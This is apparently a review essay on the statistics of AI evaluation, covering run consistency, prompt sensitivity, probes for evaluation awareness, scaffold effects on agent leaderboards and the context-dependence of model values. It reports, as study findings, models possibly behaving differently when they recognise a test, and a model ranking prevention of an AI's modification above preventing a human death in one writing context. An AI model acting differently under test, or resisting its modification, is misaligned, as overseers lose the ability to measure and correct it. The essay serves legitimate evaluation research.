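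Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of airline customer service. All the models had low outcome consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months in which the models came out, but overall reliability, a broader measure that includes consistency, improved only slightly.

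With only five runs, the published formula overestimates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent that has a 50% chance of passing each run will sometimes get the same result four or five times out of five, so its measured consistency will average 0.2 instead of 0. More runs, or a correction for the number of runs, would remove this bias.

It is also unclear how much of this consistency comes from the model. The scores describe a model together with a scaffold and a service, and each benchmark used only one scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that the remaining variation would come from sources such as server load. A provider might therefore raise an agent's consistency by making its servers insensitive to batch size, without changing the model's weights. Reasoning models did not allow a choice of temperature and ran at their providers'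 default settings, which may account for part of a gap between two models.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that more consistency isn't always better. Programmers want the same result from an automated coding step every time, but a brainstorming tool that always lists the same ideas is not much use. With a consistency score, each user can decide how much variation is acceptable. If the evaluator publishes only an average over runs, users can't tell how much the results varied.

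### One prompt and the fixed-effect fallacy

Wang mentions prompt formatting as another possible source of prediction noise. Treating it as noise works if every question gets its own randomly chosen format, because the effects then tend to cancel out across questions. But evaluators usually put the same instructions in front of every question. If those instructions suit one model better than another, they may affect thousands of answers in the same direction, and adding questions won't remove that bias.

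A model's score can depend on how the prompt is worded and formatted. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found that one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions for many tasks and found that this could change how models ranked. They called for evaluations that use several prompts.

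Single-prompt comparisons repeat a statistical mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised in studies of language in 1973. Researchers might time people reading twenty nouns and twenty verbs, find that they read the nouns faster, and conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other people would have responded differently, but not for the chance that other nouns and verbs would have given another result. The researchers had treated the words as fixed while making a claim about words in general, which Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

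An evaluator who tests models with one prompt and then compares them in general ignores how much the result might change with another prompt. Suppose model A beats model B by 4 points on a large benchmark, and the standard error due to the questions is 1 point. Suppose also that the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a claim about prompts in general, the standard error is then √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 points, which is larger than the lead. With ten prompts, the standard error falls to √(1² + 5²/10) = 1.9 points, so a 4-point lead would be about two standard errors and some evidence that model A is better across prompts.

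An evaluator who uses a single prompt also cannot estimate that 5, so the usual error bar leaves it out. As with any fixed facet, the error bar is correct only for claims about that one prompt.

### Noël's 36 framings

Evaluations could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so researchers have looked inside models for signs of this "evaluation awareness". Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows how much the results depend on the researcher's wording.

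In the usual method, researchers add a text to a set of tasks telling the model it is being tested, and record the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the text. They then do the same with a text that describes ordinary use. The difference between the two average activations defines a direction, or probe. The researchers check how well this probe separates other prompts that people have labelled as tests or as real use. The score is 0 if it does no better than chance and 0.5 if it separates them perfectly. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that this score rose with model size, while Manek (2026) reported that it fell.

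Noël wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs, or framings. The tasks inside them were identical to the last byte. The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and all 36 framings on every model. Three of the framings gave these scores:

| Text describing deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
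|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The text announcing the evaluation is the same in all three rows. A researcher who happened to choose the first row would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while the last row would lead to the opposite conclusion. The correlation of −0.82 is due almost entirely to the smallest model, since the other three have nearly equal scores. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, and both published correlations fall within the range of these 36.

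Four points can easily produce a high correlation by chance. To check this, Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves and calculated each framing's trend in both. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which implies 0.87 for the full set. So each framing gives much the same trend with different scoring prompts, but the check doesn't show that it would with four different models.

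Noël then used generalizability theory to divide up the variance in the scores. Only 0.8% of it came from differences between the models. A study with one framing had a generalizability coefficient of 0.018. If the effects are normally distributed, such a study would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding items, the prompts that the probe has to separate, would hardly help. Unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, because they don't reduce the framing-by-model variance. That figure implies that the framing-by-model variance is about 47 times the variance between models (1/0.021 − 1). Unlimited framings with the original items would raise the coefficient to 0.541, but no higher, because some models also do better on some items than on others.

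Noël also wrote 12 versions of the analysis software, all consistent with the published descriptions of the method, which leave out details such as how to treat line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

The probe scores may also not measure evaluation awareness. The labelled tests are mostly multiple-choice questions and the real-use examples are requests from users, so a simple program that counts words can separate them almost perfectly. Noël also built probes from Manek's data after scrambling the labels so that they carried no information about evaluation. These probes still reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores.

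The estimate of 0.018 comes from only four small models in one family, and it depends on the models studied. In two further families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the coefficients were 0.067 and 0.263, compared with 0.012 for Qwen2.5 when Noël recalculated it in the same way. All of these are poor, but the highest is about twenty times the lowest. Noël also designed the 36 framings deliberately, and a random sample of the framings researchers write might vary less. The results don't overturn every published finding. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend across 15 models fell only from +0.60 to +0.56 after the one correction that Noël could apply to it.

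Noël estimates that about nine framings would give a coefficient of 0.80, a conventional standard, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as these four Qwen2.5 models did, no number of framings would reach 0.80 without more items.

### Questionnaires for small models

Personality tests raise a similar problem, because the researcher has to write instructions to go with the questions and answer options. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, asking each model to answer as one of five fictional people. They wrote or collected five versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the person's description, the instructions, the questionnaire item (the original wording and four paraphrases from an existing dataset), and the symbols for the answers,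 such as 1 to 5 or A to E. This gave 625 prompts for each person and item, all intended to mean the same thing.

The researchers measured the probability that the model gave each answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. They call any shift between prompts with the same meaning a prompt artefact, and report average shifts of half a step to a full step on the five-point scale. Changing the instructions or the answer symbols generally had a larger effect than paraphrasing. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instructions and the Llama models to the symbols.

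In the smallest models, the choice of fictional person made almost no difference to the answers. It mattered more in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters, prompt artefacts explained more of the variance than the person did for many items. The answers of some very small models hardly changed when some parts of the prompt were changed. Schwager and colleagues interpret this as a failure to process the text, because a model that gives the same answers whatever the prompt contains would also look stable.

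Schwager and colleagues measured the fictional people, testing whether a model can keep the five distinct when the prompt varies. They didn't estimate differences between the models' own personalities. The descriptions may have contained too little about personality to separate the five people clearly. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and tested no large commercial models. People's answers also shift with a questionnaire's wording and format, so without a human comparison group, the study can't show whether these models' answers shift more than people's.

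### When a rewording changes the question

Sensitivity to wording can be an attribute too. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) define generalization as stable behaviour when the same request is worded differently. They tested 11 models with changes in politeness, punctuation and sentence structure, and measured how far each response moved from the response to the original wording. No model was stable throughout, and the ranking of models could reverse from one dataset to another.

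They measured the change for each prompt separately because averages can hide it. For example, Rabanser and colleagues' measure of prompt robustness divides an agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the ratio is still 1.

Omar and colleagues set the temperature to zero and compared the response to each reworded prompt with a single response to the original. Batching requests together can change a response even at that setting, so some of the instability they attribute to wording may be ordinary variation between runs. Running the original prompt several times would show how much.

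A harder problem is deciding which prompts mean the same thing. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same request, in an example from Rabanser and colleagues, and an agent that can handle only one of them has a fault. Changes in politeness are less clear, because a rude message also carries information about its writer. A model that answers a curt question more briefly may be responding sensibly, but a measure of similarity between its answers to the curt and polite versions would count the difference as instability. Omar and colleagues allow for some of this by separately measuring how far a response mirrors the prompt's style, without assuming that mirroring is a fault.

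Noël's framings differ in more than wording. One describes an agent in the middle of a job and another describes a partner in a private chat, and a model could reasonably process the two differently. The differences between framings still count as error for the claim that larger models are more aware of being tested, because that claim doesn't specify a kind of deployment. If the claim were only about models working as agents, the evaluator would need several descriptions of agent work, and the result for private chats would be a separate finding.

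An evaluator can settle much of this before the test by writing down what every version of the prompt must preserve. For a mathematics problem, that might be the correct answer. For a test of values, it must include the situation the model is asked to act in, because changing the situation can change what a good response is.

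## The model alone or the model with its scaffold

Anyone who publishes a score for an agent has to decide whether it describes the model or the whole system. Prompts raise the same question, but a new scaffold can affect an agent's results much more than a reworded instruction, because it can add tools or take over error handling as well as change the text the model gets.

An airline that buys a customer-service agent needs a score for the whole system. If the agent handles refunds correctly, the airline doesn't care how much of that is due to the model's weights and how much to software that looks up the booking before the model answers. Averaging the model's scores over scaffolds the airline will never install would only make the agent harder to compare with rival products.

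Claims about progress and risk are usually about models. A researcher who says that this year's models are better at scientific programming than last year's has to rule out the possibility that only the scaffolds improved. A government deciding whether a company may publish a model's weights has to consider scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Both need a result that holds across scaffolds, which a score from one scaffold may not provide.

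### Nine benchmarks and two objects

Hardy and colleagues estimated how well real leaderboards serve each purpose. Most of their data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a Princeton University research group runs. The leaderboard covers nine benchmarks, from web browsing to competitive programming. The data contain 29,923 attempts at single tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They also analysed the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 agent benchmarks, with nine models and four scaffolds.

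The Princeton leaderboard lacks most of the possible combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, and only nine of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, the leaderboard includes 13 models and two scaffolds, but only one model ran in both.

Such gaps make ordinary estimates of variance unstable, so Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian model. It starts with a prior, a rough distribution of plausible sizes for each source of variance, which the data then narrow. The model gives a range for each size instead of a single number. Where data are sparse, the range stays wide and depends more on the prior.

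The table gives the middle value of the range for each generalizability coefficient. All of them concern rankings, not the level of the scores.

| Benchmark | Models | Model–scaffold pairs | Reliability for models | With unlimited tasks | Reliability for systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
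| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems well, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994, but their coefficients for ranking models range from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest is for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using live websites. If the effects are normally distributed, a coefficient of 0.148 means that the leaderboard would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 63% of the time. The same scores would order two systems correctly about 95% of the time.

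More tasks would hardly help. Even with unlimited tasks, the coefficient for models would rise most on τ-bench Airline, a customer-service test, from 0.572 to 0.669. On USACO it would rise by 0.002. As on the imaginary leaderboard, most of the error comes from the model-by-scaffold variance, which extra tasks don't reduce.

A low coefficient for models can also mean that the models are nearly equal, since small interactions with the scaffold can then change their ranking. Hardy and colleagues point out that a benchmark that reliably ranked an older, more varied set of models could still fail to separate today's leading ones.

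Some of these estimates deserve little weight. When almost no model runs in two scaffolds, the data can't distinguish a good model from a good match between model and scaffold. The prior treats those two sources alike, which by itself would put the coefficient near one half. This plausibly explains much of the 0.543 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where only two of 24 models ran in both scaffolds. The figures for CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode are each based on three scaffolds, with much more overlap in the models run in them.

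Hardy and colleagues also count each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, so GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort are two of their 54 models. If the object of measurement is instead one fixed set of weights, effort is a measurement condition, like the scaffold. Some of the variance attributed to models in the study then comes from running the same weights at different settings, and the coefficients for weights alone would probably be lower.

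Hardy and colleagues estimated the dependability of percentage scores and found it consistently lower than the reliability of rankings, and near zero for several benchmarks. They conclude that these data can't support reliable absolute scores. If a rule restricted any model scoring above 50% on such a benchmark, which models it restricted would depend heavily on the choice of scaffold and tasks.

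### Agreement between scaffolds

Two examiners who mark the same essays may rank the candidates differently, and psychologists measure their agreement with inter-rater reliability. Hardy and colleagues define inter-scaffold reliability in the same way, with two randomly chosen scaffolds in place of the examiners. In terms of variances, it is:

inter-scaffold reliability = (model + model-by-task / tasks) / (model + model-by-task / tasks + model-by-scaffold + residual / tasks)

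The model-by-task variance counts as agreement here because both scaffolds use the same tasks, so a model that is unusually good at those tasks will tend to do well with both. For the imaginary leaderboard with 100 tasks, the result is (0.40 + 0.020) / (0.40 + 0.020 + 0.30 + 0.033) = 0.56.

On the real leaderboard, the estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce results from published papers. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. They don't overlap, which is reasonable evidence that scaffolds agree more on some benchmarks than on others, but the exact amount of agreement on any one benchmark is much less certain.

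The choice of scaffolds may also have lowered the agreement, because the comparison on each benchmark is between a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that benchmark. A company choosing between two general-purpose products might find that the model rankings are more similar.

A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. In the analysis of all nine benchmarks together, there was an 84% probability that the scaffold-by-task variance was larger than the model-by-task variance. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore suit different jobs, which a customer who looks only at the average would miss.

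### More benchmarks with the same number of tasks

A claim that one model is better than another at agentic work in general has to hold across benchmarks as well as scaffolds. The projected reliability for that claim is about 0.44 with a single benchmark and 0.75 with the same number of tasks spread over nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Harbor Index.

The published estimates make it possible to trace the gain. On the log-odds scale, the variance is about 0.61 between models, 0.27 for model-by-benchmark, 0.13 for model-by-scaffold and 0.30 for the interaction of all three. Leaving out the error from tasks, one benchmark in one scaffold gives:

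0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

Nine benchmarks, still with one scaffold, give:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27/9 + 0.13 + 0.30/9) = 0.76

The two variances that involve benchmarks shrink by a factor of nine. The model-by-scaffold variance stays at 0.13 and now makes up most of the error. Running each of the nine benchmarks in four scaffolds would bring the result to about 0.90. These figures are rough because the interval for the model-by-scaffold variance runs from almost zero to 0.37.

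Spreading the tasks can also save money. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full set of tests at more than $47,000. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. In a separate check, rankings from random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. The same model came first in only 83% of the samples, so small samples are better for a general ordering than for naming a winner.

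### Experiments that change the scaffold

Leaderboard data are hard to interpret because nobody planned which models would run in which scaffolds. Two other studies varied the scaffold deliberately.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, which has agents collect records that resemble trade statistics. An agent has to download the records page by page from a simulated service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean set. The benchmark's original scaffold did nearly all of this itself. With that scaffold, Claude and Kimi, which come from unrelated companies, both averaged 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8.

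The scoring rule also checked only the form of a submission, so invented records received the same mark as correct ones. To separate the two problems, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on one task in both the original scaffold and a slim one. They marked every submission under the original rule and under one that compared it with the true records. In the original scaffold, all seven models submitted the same correct data. In the slim scaffold, where the model had to make the decisions itself, four models scored 1.000 against the true records, GPT-4o scored 0.400 and the other two scored zero.

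Scores with the original scaffold didn't distinguish between models, but a buyer should prefer that scaffold because it got the right records with any of them. The slim scaffold is better for comparing models, but it also affects their scores. Llama-3.3-70B collected about 83% of the records in a version that wrote the final file automatically, but submitted an empty set when it had to write out all the records itself. Its score of zero therefore reflects difficulty copying a long list as well as any difficulty with faults and duplicates.

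Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another.

But each score came from a single attempt at 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If every task were a coin toss and the scaffold had no effect, the best and worst of four scaffolds would still differ by about 0.27 on average. Real tasks are more predictable than coin tosses, so chance would usually produce a smaller gap, but the result is still weak. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests found no significant differences and that the noise was about as large as the spread.

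The other experiment appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) built a testing framework called Corral and used it to test three models, each with two scaffolds, in eight areas of science. The tasks ranged from running a molecular simulation to identifying an unknown compound from its spectra. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, while in the tool-calling scaffold it requests tools through a structured interface.

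Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate questions, then used those estimates to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance their statistical model explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They concluded that the model determines performance and the scaffold contributes little.

The 1.5% measures only whether one scaffold is better than the other on average. It can't show whether some models do better in one and some in the other, because none of the eight statistical models they compared includes an interaction between model and scaffold. Their published scores suggest that there is one. Averaging the 17 combinations of subject and difficulty with equal weight gives:

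| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Claude is first in both scaffolds, but the other two models swap places. GPT-OSS-120B would look almost incapable of scientific work if tested only in ReAct, but it beats GPT-4o in the other scaffold. About 77% of the variance among these six averages comes from the models, 5% from the scaffolds and 18% from the interaction between model and scaffold.

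Formatting probably explains part of the swap. About 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs contained malformed output, such as missing closing tags in ReAct, and the researchers didn't add software to repair it. These failures are measurement error for someone who wants to know how well the model reasons about chemistry, but they are part of the system's performance for a company that plans to use that exact scaffold.

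### How far the studies agree

The three studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers, because they compared different kinds of scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues treat tools as part of the environment and gave every agent the same ones, so their scaffolds differed mainly in how the model expressed an action. Hardy and colleagues count providing tools as part of the scaffold and compare general-purpose scaffolds with specialised ones. ComtradeBench's original scaffold made the decisions that the benchmark was supposed to test, which gave it more scope to affect the result than a scaffold that only changes the format of a request.

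The share of variance due to models also depends on which models are compared. Ríos-García and colleagues used three models of very different strength, so the models account for a large share of the variance. The Princeton leaderboard has 54 models, many of them similar in strength. In its pooled results, models and scaffolds were about equally likely to account for more of the variance.

In all three studies, changing the scaffold changed how some models ranked or removed the differences between them. But none of the studies shows that scaffolds usually matter more than models. The τ-bench test was too small to show this, and in the other two studies, some differences between models remained when the scaffold changed.

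Ríos-García and colleagues give another argument for the importance of the model. They gave agents part of the transcript of an earlier, successful run and let them continue from there. In subjects such as machine learning, one or two successful steps raised the success rate. In identifying compounds from spectra, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that on some tasks better context can't make up for what a model lacks. A scaffold with specialised code might still solve the task while relying little on the model, as the ComtradeBench script did.

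The study's claims about behaviour have less support. It reports that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs, and it attributes such habits to the model, not the scaffold. But that figure comes only from ReAct runs, which were used because they contain written reasoning. Human annotators looked at both scaffolds and marked 240 planning statements by Claude in ReAct, compared with 34 in tool calling. For GPT-4o, they marked 33 in ReAct and 61 in tool calling. At least some of a model's apparent working style may therefore depend on the scaffold.

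### Choosing a scaffold for comparing models

A tester could compare models by running them all in one common scaffold. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 14 models and 300 tasks. It criticises two earlier benchmarks for tying the test to a full scaffold, because nobody can then attribute the result to the model itself. Its scaffold has no model-specific prompts, special cases or retry rules.

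Many testers would make the shared scaffold as simple as possible, so that it does little of the task itself. This is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it prevents a company from raising its model's score with better software. But it leaves all of the model-by-scaffold variance in the ranking, and testers can't detect that variance without a second scaffold. If Ríos-García and colleagues had used only ReAct, they could not have known that GPT-OSS-120B could do eight or nine times better with another scaffold.

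A scaffold can favour some models over others even if it is simple and every model uses it. A bare scaffold penalises models that need help with formatting or memory, as the slim version of ComtradeBench penalised Llama. Ye and colleagues modelled their scaffold on popular agent software, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so it might be expected to suit Anthropic's models, but they report a check that found no advantage for any family of models.

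Ye and colleagues gave each model the highest reasoning budget it offers, so even their settings were not identical across models. When the budget was raised from low to high, the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all three attempts rose by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points. Giving both models a low budget would have changed the comparison between them, much as the effort setting changed Astra's results in ARC Prize's Standard harness.

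The alternative is to test each model in its best scaffold. This makes sense for claims about what a model can do, especially how dangerous it is, because a capable attacker would look for a good scaffold. It is also fair to companies that design their models to work with particular tools.

The scaffold that scores highest may be the one that leaves the least for the model to do. On ComtradeBench, a search for the best scaffold would select the original one, with which every model succeeds and so does a script. Testers therefore need a rule for which decisions the model must make. Zhang and colleagues propose that a score can support a claim about a model's capability only if the model makes all the decisions that the test is meant to measure. Under this rule, a benchmark meant to test recovery from faults can't use software that retries automatically.

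Searching for the best scaffold has the same problems as searching for the best prompt, including unequal effort and the need to score the winner on fresh tasks. Even if the search is fair, the comparison is still between two systems, each with its own software, and part of any gap between them may come from that software rather than the models.

Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. For a general claim about models, this is the only one of the three approaches that measures the relevant error, but it can require a lot of testing. Their coefficients are consistent with a design in which all models share one scaffold. If that is the design, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take two scaffolds on τ-bench Airline, nine on GAIA and 23 on Online-Mind2Web, even with unlimited tasks. The real numbers could be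 much lower or higher, but two or three scaffolds are clearly too few for some benchmarks.

It is also hard to say what a sample of scaffolds should represent, because developers often write a scaffold for a particular benchmark or model. Including obsolete scaffolds that no customer would install makes the average less useful. A tester could weight scaffolds by how many people use them, but this would favour models that work well with scaffolds that are already popular. Nobody can yet sample from the population of next year's scaffolds to support a claim about them.

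A reasonable compromise is to test every model with the same few unrelated scaffolds that people use, and publish each result as well as the average. If the same model wins with every scaffold, that is some evidence that it is better than its rivals across scaffolds. If the winner changes, the tester should report no clear winner among the models, even if one combination of model and scaffold has the highest score.

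### The agent in its environment

Every agent score comes from a system working in some environment, so one might conclude that it is a mistake to look for a score of the model alone. On this view, only an agent in its environment can properly be evaluated, and nobody has observed "the model's agentic ability".

Zhang and colleagues say that a benchmark's scores should be relabeled as system performance when its scaffold makes the important decisions. This is right for ComtradeBench in its original form. Their stronger rule for τ-bench, that its scores describe only systems as long as the scaffold is uncontrolled, is also sound. Under either rule, a tester could still make claims about the model by returning the decisions to it or testing it in several scaffolds.

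A model's ability, like any universe score, is an average over conditions that nobody observes directly. The average is informative if models still differ after the conditions have been averaged out. The pooled results from the Princeton leaderboard suggest that they do, with a variance of about 0.61 between models compared with 0.13 for the general interaction between models and scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models in two ways, by their estimates of each model's own contribution and by plain average score, and compared both rankings with four outside benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement with the outside benchmarks averaged 0.79 for the ranking by estimated contribution and 0.46 for the ranking by average score. Each comparison included only six to 20 models, and the difference was not statistically clear on any single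 benchmark. Still, this is the result one would expect if part of a model's performance carries over to new software and tasks. If a ranking applied only to the systems that produced it, neither ranking should have agreed much with the outside benchmarks.

The agent-in-environment position also leaves it unclear where the unit ends. Ríos-García and colleagues put the tools in the environment, while Hardy and colleagues have the scaffold supply them, so the same search tool could belong to either. Choosing the system as the unit doesn't remove the need to generalise either. The coefficients of 0.935 and above for systems cover new tasks of the same kind from the same benchmark, so they don't imply that a system that ranks first at airline bookings will rank first at reproducing scientific papers. If the unit also includes the environment, a score in one environment gives no grounds for predicting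 performance in another.

The position is closest to the truth when the model's own contribution is too small to measure. The available data on Online-Mind2Web give hardly any basis for ranking models apart from their scaffolds, so a careful tester would publish only the ranking of systems. On CORE-Bench Hard, the same leaderboard supports rankings of both models and systems.

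## Deployment context and the stability of values and personality

A newspaper that wants a chatbot to draft articles may care whether the model behind it favours some countries over others. Most tests for such preferences ask the model a question in an otherwise empty conversation. The newspaper would use the model in a different deployment context, meaning the larger task or setting in which someone asks a model to act. If the model's preferences change when it is writing an article, the published score could mislead the newspaper, because it describes how the model answers standalone questions.

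### The case for values that belong to the model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large language models have coherent values and don't just repeat unrelated opinions from their training data. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which outcome each model preferred.

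From these choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Choices can vary between runs, so each utility is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

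A set of utilities can predict choices well only if the choices aren't haphazard, and in the study the predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

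The preferences were also stable across many changes to the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues asked the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, reworded the instructions, renamed the options and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. They report these checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and in both models the utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. Results for other tests may differ. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that answers to psychological questionnaires shifted between Chinese and English, and that the shifts varied by model.

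A value can be stable within each model and also be the same across models. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, perhaps because their training data overlap. If every large model prefers saving a life to receiving money, an evaluation can correctly attribute that preference to each of them, but the result gives a buyer no reason to choose one over another.

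### Reliable personality scores

Personality questionnaires provide another argument for model-level attributes. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two questionnaires on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They combined 50 short biographies with five versions each of the instructions and the answer scale to test each model under 1,250 different prompts.

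Models trained to follow instructions generally did well. Reliability coefficients for Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. That correlation was about zero for the base versions of Llama 2, which had no instruction training.

But Serapio-García and colleagues calculated these coefficients separately for each model, across its 1,250 prompts. The prompts told the model to answer in a way that matched the biography, so a coefficient of 0.95 means that the questionnaire reliably distinguishes one prompted profile from another when the same model plays both. It doesn't show how well the questionnaire would distinguish GPT-4o from Flan-PaLM. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim to some models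 "under specific prompting configurations".

A further experiment showed how much the scores depend on the prompt. The researchers requested nine levels of each trait by combining adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers such as "very" or "a bit". In 11 of 12 models, the requested level and the resulting score had an average correlation of at least 0.80. This is useful to a developer who wants a talkative assistant, but it also means that a high extraversion score may come from a sentence in the prompt.

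### Five models in five contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Prompts for these four tasks had a line above the question naming the task and a line below it with an instruction to reason within that task. A fifth, neutral condition contained only the question. Models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and together made over 1.2 million choices.

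In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has better vibes or more beautiful people. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, have published indicators. Each model compared all 105 pairs 20 times in every context and in both orders.

For each model and question, the researchers then compared the choices in every pair of contexts. Five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts give 300 comparisons, and the context made a statistically significant difference in 37% of them. If context had no effect, about 5% would be significant by chance. The share of significant differences was 40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the other two. Claude was the most sensitive model, with 33 significant comparisons out of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15.

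The other experiment repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes. On the whole, the orderings held. Between two contexts, the rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96. This is partly because the list includes extremes such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which hardly any context could move past each other. Within a single domain, the rankings were less stable:

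| Domain | Average correlation between contexts | Correlation for the least similar pair of contexts | Rank comparisons that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 | 7% |
| AI agency | 0.96 | 0.92 | 19% |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 | 20% |
| The model's own fate | 0.94 | 0.84 | 22% |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 | 34% |
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 | 24% |

These figures are averages over the five models, and some models changed much more. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A safety evaluator who used only the neutral question would have missed this result.

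Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Between any two contexts, rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

Some of that 2.47 must be due to chance, because five noisy estimates of an unchanging rate would also differ. The ratio also becomes erratic when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why the most unstable 5% of pairs shifted by a factor of about 38 or more in the average model.

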